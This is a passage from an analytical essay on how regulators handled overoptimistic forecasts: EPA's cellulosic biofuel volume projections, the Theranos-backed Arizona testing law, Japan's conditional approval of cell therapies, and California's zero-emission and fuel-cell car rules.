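| 2011 | 250 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 6.9 | 8.65 | about 0.02 |

*Millions of gallons.*

The cuts spared refiners most of the original obligation, but the 2012 projection was still almost 400 times the roughly 22,000 gallons that producers made. Refiners could not buy the missing fuel, so they had to pay for substitute credits or carry the shortfall into the next year, when the fuel might again be unavailable.

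### The duty to forecast neutrally

The American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, challenged EPA's 2012 projection in court and won in January 2013. EPA had written that it meant to balance the uncertainty about output against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry", and that a low figure might depress the market for the fuel.

Williams (2013), in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote for the appeals court that EPA had no authority to tilt its projection toward the outcome it wanted. The agency owed refiners a neutral projection, one that aimed only at accuracy. The law as a whole was meant to increase the use of renewable fuel, but this clause required a prediction of what would actually happen. Its purpose was to keep refiners from having to buy more fuel than producers had made, and a hopeful projection would defeat that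 purpose.

A neutral projection can be too high most of the time. Suppose a new plant has a one in five chance of making 10 million gallons and will otherwise make nothing. The neutral projection is the average, 2 million gallons. It will be too high by 2 million four times in five and too low by 8 million once in five, so the expected error in each direction is 1.6 million. Williams defined a tilted method as one designed so that expected overestimates exceed expected underestimates. EPA's own explanation proved that its method was tilted, which a year of zero output would not have done.

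The oil companies had also objected that EPA took its numbers largely from the owners of the plants, who had predicted substantial output for 2011 and produced none. The court rejected this argument because producers were an almost unavoidable source and EIA used them too. EPA could rely on them if it treated what they said "with suitable caution". One cautious approach was EIA's assumption that a commercial plant would run at 25% of capacity in its first year, whereas EPA worked from the start-up dates that owners expected. EIA's figures were lower than EPA's in 2011 and 2012 but still far too high, because its assumption did not account for plants that failed to open.

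Biofuel producers argued that the challenge came too late because EPA had used the same approach a year earlier and nobody had sued in time. The court answered that a method of prediction "can look more arbitrary the longer it is applied". It may be reasonable for an agency to adopt an untested method when it has no experience to go on. But once the method had predicted 6.6 million gallons and the result was zero, keeping it was a separate decision, which EPA had to justify in light of that failure.

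EPA's last defence was that courts had often let it set standards ahead of existing technology, as with diesel engines. The court replied that the companies under pressure in those cases had the skills to solve the problem. Williams described the cellulosic policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." Those customers were refiners, who lacked such skills. They did not design the new plants or stand to profit from them, so penalising them could do little to make the plants work.

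This reasoning goes a little too far, since a guaranteed customer does help a producer raise money. But the statute already provided that guarantee. Inflating the forecast did not strengthen it, and only made refiners pay in years when the fuel was not produced.

The oil companies lost on a second issue that involved much more fuel. Cellulosic biofuel counts toward a wider requirement for "advanced" biofuels, which EPA had not lowered. The court agreed that imported sugarcane ethanol and biodiesel could plausibly fill the gap of 490 million gallons. The promise of cellulosic fuel thus created a market for other companies' products while cellulosic producers had almost nothing to sell. EPA kept requiring other advanced biofuels to fill part of the gap until it set the 2018 requirements.

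The ruling did not immediately produce better forecasts. EPA's *2013 Cellulosic Biofuel Standard* describes how the agency revised the 2013 requirement to equal actual production once that year's figures were in. The revised requirement was accurate, but it was published after the year had ended, too late for anyone to use in planning.

### Working out the discount

EPA's later method began with a range for each group of plants. The bottom of the range was usually zero for plants that had never produced steadily, and the previous 12 months' output for established plants. To find the top, EPA calculated each plant's output from its expected opening date and capacity, assuming that production would build up evenly over six months. EPA then used the lower of this result and the company's own forecast, so a company could not raise the top of the range by claiming more than its plant could make.

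EPA then chose a point within the range, which it called a percentile. For 2016 the range for new plants was 0 to 76 million gallons, and EPA chose the 25th percentile, which was 19 million, a quarter of the way from the bottom to the top. The plants made 1.06 million gallons, or about the first percentile.

For 2017, EPA again used the 25th percentile of a range, this time 0 to 33 million gallons, and projected 8 million. By the autumn it expected the year's output to be 6.07 million gallons, or the 18th percentile.

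EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard Program* (2017) averaged these two results, 1 and 18, to set the percentile for 2018, and rounded the average from 9.5 to 10. The range for new plants was 0 to 47 million gallons, and a tenth of the way up that range is 4.7 million, so EPA projected 5 million. This is a track-record discount, which reduces an industry's forecast according to how far its earlier forecasts missed.

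EPA treated established plants the same way. They had reached the 43rd percentile of their range in 2016. In 2017 EPA expected them to produce less than the bottom of their range, which put them at minus 18. The two percentiles averaged about 12, which gave 9 million gallons when applied to a range of 7 million to 24 million. By using a negative percentile, EPA allowed for the possibility that plants already in operation would produce less than they had the year before, which it had previously assumed would not happen.

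For 2018, EPA projected 14 million gallons from the two groups combined. If it had kept the percentiles from the previous two years, the 25th for new plants and the 50th for established ones, it would have projected about 27 million. Actual output was 10.6 million.

| Year | Range for new plants | Percentile used | Projection | Output | Percentile that would have been right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
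| 2016 | 0–76 | 25th | 19 | 1.06 | 1st |
| 2017 | 0–33 | 25th | 8 | 8.79 | 27th |
| 2018 | 0–47 | 10th | 5 | 2.87 | 6th |
| 2019 | 0–10 | 12th | 1 | 0 | 0th |

*Millions of gallons. The 2017 output is the final figure, which was higher than the estimate EPA used when it set the percentile for 2018.*

The British uplifts are also based on past misses, but most of their percentages date from a single study, while EPA recalculated its discount every year. To stay current, EPA had to rely on a very small sample. The lists of new producers for 2016 to 2018 contained nine companies or groups of plants, including DuPont, Abengoa and Poet, so one good or bad year at a single plant could change the average a lot. The final figure for 2017 showed that the old 25th percentile had been almost exactly right for that year.

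### "Backwards looking"

Producers objected that a discount of this kind would always understate a technology that was about to grow quickly. In a February 2018 letter to the head of EPA, published by the biotechnology trade group BIO (2018), the industry argued that the new method relied too heavily on historical trends. Its main example was corn kernel fibre, the tough outer part of the grain. Ordinary ethanol plants already handled the fibre, so they could use it without building much. The industry promised that they could make "hundreds of millions of gallons" of cellulosic ethanol from it in the near term.

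One part of the argument is that if a technology has just crossed a threshold, its record comes from a stage that has ended, so an average of past misses will be wrong in a predictable direction. The other is that a low forecast can be self-fulfilling, because it lowers the requirement, which lowers the price of credits and discourages investment. BIO could cite EPA's 2017 statement that plants using corn fibre had generally done better than the agency had projected.

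Other producers called the method "backwards looking" in comments on the 2019 requirements. Some asked for no discount, and others wanted EPA to judge each plant separately. The second request is reasonable in principle, because a group discount treats careful and careless companies alike and gives neither a reason to forecast better. EPA replied that it lacked the data and expertise to judge every plant, and that it had tried this from 2010 to 2013 "with very poor results". It also pointed out that the top of the range used new information about each plant, so the method was only partly historical.

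The worry that low forecasts are self-fulfilling because they discourage investment is harder to dismiss, but the court's 2013 ruling prohibited raising a forecast to encourage investment. If low requirements hold back a useful fuel, Congress can openly offer a larger subsidy while the forecast stays neutral.

### What producers went on to make

New plants made 2.87 million gallons in 2018 and none in 2019, so the discounted projections were still too high. Established plants also fell short. The final figure for liquid fuel in 2018 was a quarter below EPA's projection of 14 million gallons, which EPA had at first judged exactly right based on nine months of data.

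Two years is a short trial, and EPA's procedures may have slowed the fuel BIO was promoting. Ethanol plants process starch and fibre together, and they could earn cellulosic credits only after EPA approved a way to measure how much of the ethanol came from the fibre. BIO complained about the delay in the same letter. By 2026 EPA's projections included ethanol from corn fibre, but other fuel still supplied most of the cellulosic total.

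Rotting waste in landfills gives off methane, which operators can clean, compress and sell as fuel for trucks and buses. In 2014 EPA moved landfill gas into the cellulosic category, reasoning that much of the waste is plant material. The technology was mature and cheap, and landfill gas soon made up most of the fuel in that category.

| Year | Liquid fuel: projected | Liquid fuel: actual | Biogas: projected | Biogas: actual |
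|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 23 | 4.1 | 207 | 186 |
| 2017 | 13 | 11.8 | 298 | 240 |
| 2018 | 14 | 10.6 | 274 | 303 |
| 2019 | 20 | 15.5 | 399 | 418 |

*Millions of gallons, adjusted for energy content. EPA estimated the last three months of 2019.*

Biogas supports the producers' objection better. Up to 2017, EPA projected output plant by plant, mostly from information the industry supplied. It expected 26 new plants to start producing in 2017, but only two had by the end of September. It then switched to projecting total output from the industry's recent growth. Output had risen 21.6% from one 12-month period to the next, so the agency increased the 2016 figure of 185 million gallons by 21.6% twice, which gave 274 million for 2018.

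This projection was about 10% too low, and the next year's was about 5% too low. Producers were right that a method based on past growth can underestimate output when an industry's growth is accelerating. But the plant-by-plant forecast for 2017, which many of them wanted EPA to bring back, had been 24% too high. The new method also gave companies less opportunity to influence the result. EPA compared full years partly so that producers could not raise the growth rate by shifting output into particular months.

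Congress had created the market for cellulosic credits in the hope of turning grass and crop waste into liquid fuel, but in 2017 most of the money went to companies that collected gas from rubbish. Credits for that year sold for an average of $2.73 in its first nine months. At that price, the year's 251 million credits were worth nearly $690 million, and about 95% of them came from biogas. Refiners paid for the credits and probably passed at least part of the cost on to drivers.

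### The shortfalls of 2023 to 2025

The 2007 law set volumes only through 2022, after which EPA had to set its own. In July 2023 it set cellulosic requirements for three years at once: 840 million gallons for 2023, 1.09 billion for 2024 and 1.38 billion for 2025. EPA had to forecast up to two and a half years ahead, compared with about one year for earlier rules, and all three figures were too high.

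| Year | Required | Available | Shortfall | EPA's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 840 million | about 759 million, by refiners' count | 10% | Refused to lower the requirement |
| 2024 | 1.09 billion | 1.01 billion | 7% | Lowered it in June 2025 |
| 2025 | 1.38 billion | 1.21 billion | 12% | Lowered it in 2026 |

These misses were tiny compared with those of 2010 to 2012, and were in the opposite direction from the one producers had warned about. However, they concern biogas far more than new liquid-fuel plants, so they do not test the discount on those plants.

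When refiners asked for relief from the 2023 requirement, EPA (2024) refused. The agency reasoned that refiners had enough unused credits from the year before to comply, and that any that fell short could carry a deficit into 2024. It added that lowering the requirement would disrupt the market and could reduce future demand for cellulosic fuel. Growth Energy, a trade group for ethanol producers, asked to join the resulting lawsuit on EPA's side, saying in its announcement that it wanted the programme to keep working as Congress intended.

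The concern about future demand resembles the reasoning the court had rejected in 2013. EPA was now declining to correct a forecast rather than biasing one, but part of its reason was again to support the industry. The spare credits are a stronger argument, because they meant refiners did not have to buy fuel that had never been produced.

A year later there were fewer spare credits. The refiners' trade group, AFPM, called the 2024 requirement "impossible to meet" and cited consultants who expected a shortage of 115 million credits. This time EPA agreed to a reduction, which it announced in *Partial Waiver of 2024 Cellulosic Biofuel Volume Requirement* (2025) on 13 June 2025, more than five months after 2024 had ended.

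The shortage in 2025 arose instead because too few trucks and buses could run on the gas. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026) reports that producers generated 1.29 billion credits, but that about 80 million could not count toward the requirement. Most of those were for gas that had gone to uses other than transport, a category that grew from 0.4 million credits in 2024 to 74.5 million in 2025. EPA had warned in 2017 that projecting from past growth would stop working once biogas approached the total amount of gas that vehicles used.

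A record of producers' past misses would not have revealed the problem, because the constraint was on the customers' side. Shorter forecasts would have helped, and in 2026 EPA set requirements for two years instead of three, citing the greater uncertainty of longer forecasts.

In the 2026 rule, EPA also said it must lower the requirement whenever production falls short, which is difficult to reconcile with its refusal to do so for 2023. EPA acknowledged the refusal in a footnote.

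Cellulosic output passed 1 billion gallons in 2024, 11 years after the 2013 date set by the 2007 law, and most of the fuel was a gas that the law's sponsors had not had in mind. Refiners sued over the 2026 rule on 29 May, and three days later biogas producers challenged its reduction of the 2025 requirement, according to Ethanol Producer Magazine's *RNG Coalition files lawsuit challenging EPA’s partial waiver of 2025 cellulosic RVO*.

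## Theranos in Arizona and conditional approval in Japan, 2013–2026

Theranos helped write the Arizona law of April 2015 that let people order any laboratory test without a doctor. Five months earlier, Japan had begun to allow the sale of treatments made from living cells before anyone had shown that they worked. Refiners lost money when biofuel companies missed their forecasts, but in these two cases patients' health was also at risk. Arizona asked Theranos for no evidence, while Japan required manufacturers to supply it by a set date. The manufacturers of two of the first four treatments approved in this way failed to do so.

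### How the Arizona law passed

Theranos began selling blood tests to the public in 2013, mainly at Walgreens pharmacies around Phoenix. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, said the company could run most tests on a few drops from a fingertip, at half the usual price or less. Arizonans could already order some tests for themselves, such as cholesterol, but needed a doctor's order for others, such as allergy tests.

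Parloff (2015) reported in *Theranos jump-starts consumer lab testing* that Theranos wrote the bill with the staff of Heather Carter, a state representative. Because of her family's medical history, Carter wanted to be able to order certain tests without seeing a doctor each time, and she raised the subject when she first met Holmes.

*Ducey signs legislation to allow lab testing without a doctor's order* (Fischer, 2015) reports the supporters' arguments for the bill. Carter called the old limits outdated. Governor Doug Ducey expected laboratories to post their prices and compete for customers. Holmes argued that 40% to 60% of people never took the tests their doctors ordered, and that people who could test themselves would catch diseases before they had symptoms. Eric Meyer, a physician who led the House Democrats, supported the bill but warned that people could spend thousands of dollars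 on irrelevant tests. The Arizona Medical Association and a rival company, Sonora Quest Laboratories, opposed it. The House passed the bill 60–0 and the Senate 26–2.

Ducey signed it on 6 April at Theranos's laboratory in Scottsdale, with Holmes standing behind him. According to Phoenix New Times' *Author John Carreyrou Tells How Theranos Scammed Doug Ducey and Arizona*, Ducey called Holmes "a game-changer in the medical field".

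### What legislators could have checked

In 2016, a columnist who had watched Holmes lobby the House leadership wrote in This Is Tucson that legislators asked whether patients would understand their results, but never whether the technology worked. Holmes told them that the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger sat on her board. Neither was an expert on blood tests, but their rank may have made her more credible.

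Holmes said her device was already in use, so legislators could have checked her claim without making a prediction, whereas reactor builders and biofuel companies had made claims about the future. In February 2015, while the bill was before the legislature, the medical researcher John Ioannidis pointed out in the Journal of the American Medical Association that Theranos had published nothing in peer-reviewed journals (Wilson, 2015, *JAMA Questions Theranos's Approach to Science*). Anyone who visited a Theranos centre could also have learned that the company still drew ordinary vials of blood for some tests.

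A direct comparison would not have been difficult. For *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults* (2016), Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues had 60 healthy adults in the Phoenix area take 22 common tests at Theranos and two large competitors. BioPharma Dive, a trade publication, reported that Theranos was 1.6 times as likely to return an abnormal result and 12.5 times as likely to give no result. Theranos disputed the study.

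Legislators have a partial defence, because the federal government, rather than the state, is mainly responsible for the accuracy of medical laboratories, and Theranos's laboratory in Scottsdale had a federal licence. But the state later alleged that the company had been breaking federal laboratory rules since November 2013, so the licence was poor evidence that its results were reliable.

### The collapse

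In October 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that the device, called the Edison, did not work properly and that Theranos ran most of its tests on ordinary machines. The Arizona Attorney General's Office alleged in its *Civil Complaint* that the company had stopped using the Edison in about June 2015 but kept making false claims about its technology until at least September. An internal review in January 2016 found "a global and long-term failure of the quality control program" for one version of the device. That May, Theranos voided every result that version had produced in 2014 and 2015, and by the end of October it had closed its Arizona centres and laboratory.

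Theranos sold about 1.5 million tests to more than 175,000 Arizonans. It voided or corrected about 834,000 of the 7.9 million results they produced, more than one in ten. In April 2017 it agreed to repay the $4.65 million its Arizona customers had spent and to pay $200,000 in penalties. The settlement, which the Arizona Attorney General's Office announced in *AG Brnovich Obtains $4.65 Million for Arizonans Who Purchased Theranos Blood Tests*, also barred the company from running a laboratory in the state for two years. Theranos denied breaking the state's consumer-fraud law.

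The refunds averaged about $27 per customer and did not cover the consequences of a wrong result. One man sued, saying that a faulty Theranos test had missed his risk of heart trouble and that he then had a heart attack.

The new law probably caused little of this harm. It took effect on 3 July 2015, after Theranos had reportedly stopped using the Edison. If the state's dates are right, the voided Edison results came from tests that doctors had ordered or that the old law already allowed. The company gained the governor's public endorsement in April, when doctors and former employees were already telling a reporter about its errors. From July it could also sell any test directly to the public, which it did for another 15 months. Steve Farley, one of the two senators who voted against the bill, said Theranos had needed Arizona's customers rather than the state's money.

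### A law that outlasted the company

Counsel Stack's *§ 36-468*, an online copy of the statute, lists the law as still in force in 2026. In 2018 Ducey's spokesperson said the law "wasn't about one company" and had expanded patients' access to tests. That defence is reasonable, since none of the main arguments for the bill required a finger-prick device. By Theranos's count, 27 other states already let people order their own tests, though usually because no law forbade it.

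Competitors have since used the law too. Sonora Quest, which had opposed it, started its own service for people without a doctor's order, according to Chamber Business News. Sonora Quest's medical director told van Blokland that such tests were a small part of the business (*Patient Ordered Lab Tests, Post-Theranos*).

The best argument against the law is that it encourages healthy people to take tests they don't need. Laboratories usually set the normal range for a test so that 95% of healthy people fall within it. A healthy person who takes 20 unrelated tests therefore has a 64% chance of at least one abnormal result (1 − 0.95²⁰), even if the laboratory makes no mistakes. The paper *Wellness testing in blood donation* warns that such results lead to further tests and procedures with no clear benefit.

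Arizona's section 36-468 leaves customers to follow up on unusual results, and the laboratory's report must state in bold type that the person tested is responsible for consulting a doctor. Doctors are not liable for ignoring the results of tests they did not order, and laboratories may not bill insurers for these tests. The law is therefore most useful to people who know which test they need and can afford it.

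The law also left out a requirement for proficiency testing, which Carter herself later tried to add. In proficiency testing, an outside body sends a laboratory samples whose correct results it already knows, then grades the laboratory's answers. Federal rules require this for many common tests. In 2019 Carter, by then a state senator, sponsored a bill that would have required it for every test that had an approved programme. The bill, described in the Arizona House of Representatives' *SB 1337*, passed the Senate but died in the House. A narrower version in 2020, five years after the original law passed, covered only tests taken without a doctor's order. The House passed it 60–0, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2433*, but LegiScan's *Clinical laboratories; proficiency testing* (2020) shows no progress after 10 March 2020, shortly before the pandemic interrupted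 the session.

### Japan's early approvals

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group at Kyoto University turned ordinary mouse cells into induced pluripotent stem cells (iPS cells), which can develop into almost any kind of tissue. Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2012. Many people in Japan hoped that doctors would soon be able to replace damaged hearts, nerves and eyes, and that Japanese companies would lead the field.

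Researchers wanted faster approval for such treatments, and Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's government made it part of its plan for economic growth. Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Japan's Conditional/Time-Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine*, describe the aim as making Japan a world leader in regenerative medicine, the repair of the body with cells or tissue. The state also funded the research. AMED, the government's medical research agency, reports in *Japan's R&D and Application Practices* (2026) that it has supported iPS work continuously since 2015. The government was therefore promoting the technology while judging whether individual products worked, the conflict that Joly described in other fields.

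The scheme took effect in November 2014 and grants conditional approval, which lets a maker sell a product for a limited time while gathering evidence that it works. The maker must provide safety data first, but regulators need only presume that the product is effective. Verma and Arora (2026), in *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy*, point out that the law sets no minimum effect or statistical standard for this presumption. Officials decide case by case. National health insurance can pay for the treatment in the meantime, and the company must apply for full approval within a period of up to seven years.

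The table shows what regulators knew when they approved the first four products and two more in 2026.

| Product | Condition | Approved | Evidence at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSheet | Severe heart failure | September 2015 | 7 patients: none improved, 2 got worse | Refused full approval in July 2024 |
| Stemirac | Spinal cord injury | December 2018 | 13 patients: 12 improved by at least one grade | Still conditional in November 2024 |
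| Collategene | Blocked arteries in the legs | March 2019 | 19 of 27 treated patients improved, against 4 of 13 on placebo | Withdrawn in 2024 |
| Delytact | Malignant brain tumour | June 2021 | 13 patients: 12 alive after a year | Still conditional in November 2024 |
| ReHeart | Severe heart failure | March 2026 | 8 patients: all improved | Proof due within seven years |
| Amchepry | Parkinson's disease | March 2026 | 6 patients: transplanted cells made dopamine in all | Proof due within seven years |

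*The Collategene figures combine two groups in one trial, which had different measures of improvement. A separate study without a placebo found improvement in 6 of 9 patients.*

### HeartSheet and Collategene

Osaka University and the medical device company Terumo developed HeartSheet. Technicians grew muscle cells from the patient's leg into thin sheets, and surgeons laid these on the heart. After 26 weeks, the heart's pumping ability had not improved in any of the trial's seven patients. Regulators approved the product anyway, on the ground that they could expect it to be effective.

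Terumo had five years to report on 60 treated patients and 120 similar patients who had not received the sheets, according to *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval of regenerative medicine*. Halfway through, it had recruited fewer than ten. *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand* says officials then gave the company three more years. Terumo eventually submitted results for 49 treated patients and 102 controls. The treated patients' hearts did not pump better, and there was no convincing sign that the treatment delayed death from heart disease. On 19 July 2024 a health ministry committee decided against full approval, and Terumo stopped sales the next day, almost nine years after the first approval.

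Each treatment cost ¥14.76 million, or about $99,000, so treating 49 patients would have cost about $4.9 million, most of it from public insurance. That is a small sum for a national health system, but patients also paid part of the price and underwent chest surgery for a treatment that nobody had shown to work.

Collategene, a gene therapy from AnGes, was supposed to make new blood vessels grow in the legs of people with severely blocked arteries. Its early evidence was much better than HeartSheet's because it came from a randomised, placebo-controlled trial in which neither doctors nor patients knew who was getting the treatment. But the analysis included only 40 patients, and even a well-designed trial that small can mislead. AnGes's post-approval study failed to confirm the benefit, and the company withdrew the product.

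Verma and Arora call HeartSheet the only regenerative product in Japan whose sale ended because of evidence gathered after approval. Collategene seems to fit that description too. The difference is that the ministry ruled on HeartSheet, whereas AnGes withdrew before the ministry ruled on Collategene.

### The iPS approvals of 2026

On 6 March 2026, Japan's health ministry conditionally approved the world's first two treatments made from iPS cells. *Japan gives first-ever approval to regenerative medicine products using iPS cells* (2026), from the country's science and technology agency, JST, describes the trials. ReHeart is a sheet of heart muscle grown from a donor's iPS cells. Its maker, Cuorips, grew out of the same Osaka research that had produced HeartSheet, so HeartSheet's failure did not end support for its successor. All eight patients in the ReHeart trial had milder symptoms and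 better heart function afterwards. In the trial of Amchepry, made by Sumitomo Pharma, surgeons put young nerve cells into the brains of seven people with Parkinson's disease. The cells produced dopamine, the chemical these patients lack, in all six whose response doctors could evaluate. That result is promising, but it does not establish how much the patients' movement improved.

Neither trial had a control group, so nobody knows how many patients would have improved without the treatment. Patients in a heart trial also receive close attention and may have their drugs adjusted, which could help them. The chance that all eight would have improved without the sheet is about 1 in 250 if half of such patients improve anyway, but about 1 in 6 if 80% do. The Progress Educational Trust's *World's first approval of iPS cell therapies for commercial use* quotes the surgeon Hiroshi Kawaguchi, who made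 a similar criticism and added that doctors had followed the patients for only one to two years.

Yamanaka welcomed the approvals but said doctors still had to confirm safety and effectiveness in many more patients. Japan Today's *1st public insurance-covered iPS heart sheet surgery conducted in Japan* reported the first heart sheet operation under public insurance in September 2026. News On Japan's *First Parkinson's Patient Receives iPS Cell Treatment at Kyoto University Hospital* reported that the first Parkinson's patient to receive Amchepry since its approval had surgery in early October.

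### Does Japan's system work?

In the system's defense, Verma and Arora argue that the decision on HeartSheet proved conditional approval was not permanent in practice. Hakariya and colleagues criticize the system but agree that the ministry judged the final evidence fairly. They object to the 2015 approval because none of the seven patients had improved, and they worry that other weak products will stay on sale for years at public expense.

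Both points are right. The scheme has been strict about ending approvals but lax about granting them. Two of the first four products have reached a verdict, and both failed. That sample is too small to calculate a failure rate, but the failures are a good reason to be cautious about the next presumption of effectiveness. However, HeartSheet is not a close precedent for ReHeart in one respect, because ReHeart's first patients did improve.

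The final test can also give the wrong result. In March 2024 the ministry published guidance with suggested study sizes. At those sizes, a treatment that works as well as expected would have an 80% chance of passing, and a useless one would have a 5% chance. These are reasonable odds for rare conditions, but they assume that the treated and untreated groups are otherwise alike. That is hard to ensure once patients can get the treatment through insurance, because few will agree to be assigned at random. Hakariya and colleagues therefore want companies to start the confirmatory trial before conditional approval, as American regulators often require.

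Arizona's law had neither a deadline nor a test, so it took former employees, a newspaper and federal inspectors to discover that Theranos's device was unreliable. Yet an expiry date like Japan's would have suited Arizona badly, because conditional approval applies to one product and can end with it, while the Arizona law gave everyone a general right. If the law had lapsed when Theranos failed, customers of laboratories with accurate tests would have lost that right too. The proficiency requirement Carter proposed in 2019 fits such a law better, because it would have stopped an unreliable laboratory from selling a test without changing what other laboratories could sell.

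Officials can extend Japan's deadline, which weakens it. HeartSheet's three-year extension brought in enough patients for a judgement, but it also kept an ineffective product on sale for longer. Cuorips and Sumitomo Pharma have until March 2033 to show that their treatments work.

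## Hydrogen cars and driverless cars, 1990–2026

Japan extended HeartSheet's deadline once, but California rewrote its requirement for pollution-free cars four times between 1996 and 2003. The last of these revisions let carmakers postpone most of their battery cars while they worked on hydrogen ones. Hydrogen cars never sold in large numbers. Driverless cars missed the dates their makers had given, but by late 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million paid rides a week.

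### California's quota

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, ordered the seven largest carmakers to sell cars that gave off no exhaust. The board's *Updated Informative Digest* lists the original quotas as 2% of each company's new cars from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. The order did not specify a technology, but the board expected battery cars.

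General Motors (GM) had unintentionally helped bring about the quota. Collantes (2005), in *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate*, found that GM's decision to introduce an electric car, the Impact, gave the board's staff the courage to propose it. This was an unusually direct example of Van Lente's promise-requirement cycle, since one company's announcement became a legal obligation for the whole industry. The board also assumed that an order would bring batteries to market, as earlier orders had done for the catalytic converter. Collantes considers this a poor comparison, because a battery car was a much more radical change.

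Batteries were not ready in time. In 1996 the California Air Resources Board dropped the quotas for the years before 2003, and carmakers agreed to put more than 1,800 battery cars on the road as a demonstration. In 1998 the board let very clean petrol cars count toward most of the 10%, and in 2001 it let hybrids count toward half of the rest. It puts the remaining requirement at 4,450 to 15,450 zero-emission cars, starting in 2003 (California Air Resources Board, 2026). GM and DaimlerChrysler sued, and in June 2002 a federal judge blocked the rules for 2003 and 2004. The judge thought the rules' treatment of hybrids probably amounted to regulating fuel economy, which federal law bars states from doing.

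### The fuel-cell option

A fuel cell combines hydrogen with oxygen from the air to make electricity, and gives off only water. Drivers could refuel a fuel-cell car in minutes, while the battery cars of the time went 70 to 100 miles and then took hours to charge. In January 1998, The Auto Channel carried an industry advocate's statement that Daimler expected to make fuel-cell cars in commercial quantities by 2004. GM planned to have a production-ready car by the same year, according to IndustryWeek.

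By the end of 2002, few people still believed those dates. When Toyota and Honda delivered their first fuel-cell cars in California that December, their representatives warned that it would be decades before anyone could buy one in a showroom. The board's staff admitted that the timetable had become less certain.

In April 2003 the California Air Resources Board gave carmakers a new way to meet their obligation for zero-emission cars. A company could make its share of about 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008 and use hybrids to meet the rest. The industry's total would then rise to 2,500 fuel-cell cars for 2009 to 2011, 25,000 for 2012 to 2014 and 50,000 for 2015 to 2017. Battery cars could replace up to half of these, but until 2011 a company needed ten full-size battery cars to replace one fuel-cell car.

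The California Air Resources Board's *The 2003 Amendments to the California Zero Emission Vehicle Program Regulations* (2004) explains the reasoning. A mid-size battery car cost about $17,000 more than an ordinary one, and the board's consultant expected the battery alone to cost at least $7,500 even in mass production. The staff assumed that each fuel-cell car would at first cost an extra $1 million, falling to $10,000 by 2012. When a member of the public asked for proof that the technology would be ready when promised, the board replied, "As far as proof of future success – we obviously have none." It relied instead on the several billion dollars that carmakers had invested, which it thought they would not have spent without expecting a profit.

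That investment was better evidence of sincere belief than a speech, because it cost money. But spending is convincing only if it exceeds what the company gains by being believed. The board estimated that if every carmaker took the new option, the industry would save between $0.6 billion and $4.7 billion by 2011, compared with the 2001 rules. Even a company with only modest hopes for fuel cells might therefore have kept investing. A sincere forecast could also be wrong, as reactor manufacturers found when they lost money on their fixed-price contracts.

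### How battery cars overtook hydrogen

Alec Brooks had warned the board against this bet. He worked for AC Propulsion, which built electric cars and so had an interest in the outcome. In *Perspectives on Fuel Cell and Battery Electric Vehicles*, Brooks (2002) calculated that making a kilogram of hydrogen from water took about 60 kilowatt-hours of electricity, enough to drive a Honda fuel-cell car 50 miles. That is 1.2 kilowatt-hours a mile, four times what a battery-powered Toyota used. Brooks also proposed building car batteries from thousands of the small lithium cells used in laptops, and estimated a range of 160 to 200 miles. The board's consultant thought lithium batteries were unlikely to become cheaper than nickel ones, which would cost at least $250 per kilowatt-hour.

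Tesla's first car, which went on sale in 2008, used almost 7,000 laptop-type cells and technology licensed from AC Propulsion, and could travel more than 200 miles on a charge. By 2024 the average lithium battery pack cost about $115 per kilowatt-hour, according to the research firm BloombergNEF. Brooks was wrong about the sodium-nickel battery recommended in the same talk, which few carmakers adopted. But the board's pessimism about batteries proved as serious a mistake as its optimism about fuel cells. In 2017 Daimler's chief executive said that cheaper batteries had made fuel cells uncompetitive (Morris, 2017, *Daimler Steps Back From Fuel-Cell Car Development*).

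The 2003 schedule implied up to 77,750 fuel-cell cars in California by 2017. The California Air Resources Board cut the numbers in 2008, after the largest carmakers asked for more time and complained about the lack of hydrogen stations, according to Automotive Fleet. By February 2017 Toyota had sold only 2,840 of its Mirai fuel-cell cars worldwide. The board's *2025 Annual Evaluation of Fuel Cell Electric Vehicle Deployment* (2025) counted about 14,100 fuel-cell cars registered in the state in April 2025, 291 fewer than a year earlier and the first recorded fall. By then Californians had bought more than two million battery cars and plug-in hybrids.

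Forecasts for fuel-cell cars kept shrinking. *Joint Agency Staff Report on Assembly Bill 126* (Crowell and Acharya, 2025) reported that carmakers had cut their projection to 18,400 cars by 2027, but in its evaluation that December, the board expected only 16,210 by 2028. Taxpayers had put $174 million into hydrogen stations for cars, according to the California Energy Commission, or about $12,000 for every fuel-cell car on the road. Drivers could not rely on the stations, because the average one was available only about 60% of the time.

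### Did the promise cause the delay?

California began weakening its quota in 1996, before fuel cells were a serious prospect, because batteries were not ready. It weakened the quota again in 2003 because a court had blocked the rules and batteries were still expensive. Carmakers had opposed the quota throughout, and the board would probably have weakened it in 2003 even if nobody had promised fuel cells. This history is consistent with Brooks's statement to the board that fuel-cell work "gives automakers an excuse to ask for relief on battery electric vehicles".

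The promise of fuel cells could have affected the board's decision even if it was an excuse. The board's staff wrote that under the old rules, carmakers would have needed to develop more battery cars to fill the years until fuel cells were ready. The new option removed that need. Collantes analysed testimony from the 2003 hearing and found that people who thought fuel cells promising tended to favour the staff's revision, although this does not show which opinion came first. The board was not neutral, since it had helped found a partnership with carmakers to develop fuel-cell cars. Most likely, cost and litigation caused the delay, while the promise of fuel cells determined what California accepted in return. That promise allowed the board to require very few cars immediately without abandoning its goal.

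The immediate harm to air quality was probably small. By the board's figures, a zero-emission car would avoid 31 pounds of smog-forming pollution over its life, and one of the very clean petrol cars would avoid 4.5 pounds. Carmakers were already marketing about 140,000 of those petrol cars in the 2003 model year, enough to avoid more pollution than 15,450 zero-emission cars would have. The damage to battery development may have been greater. Battery makers had told the board's advisers in the 1990s that the quota was instrumental in attracting investors.

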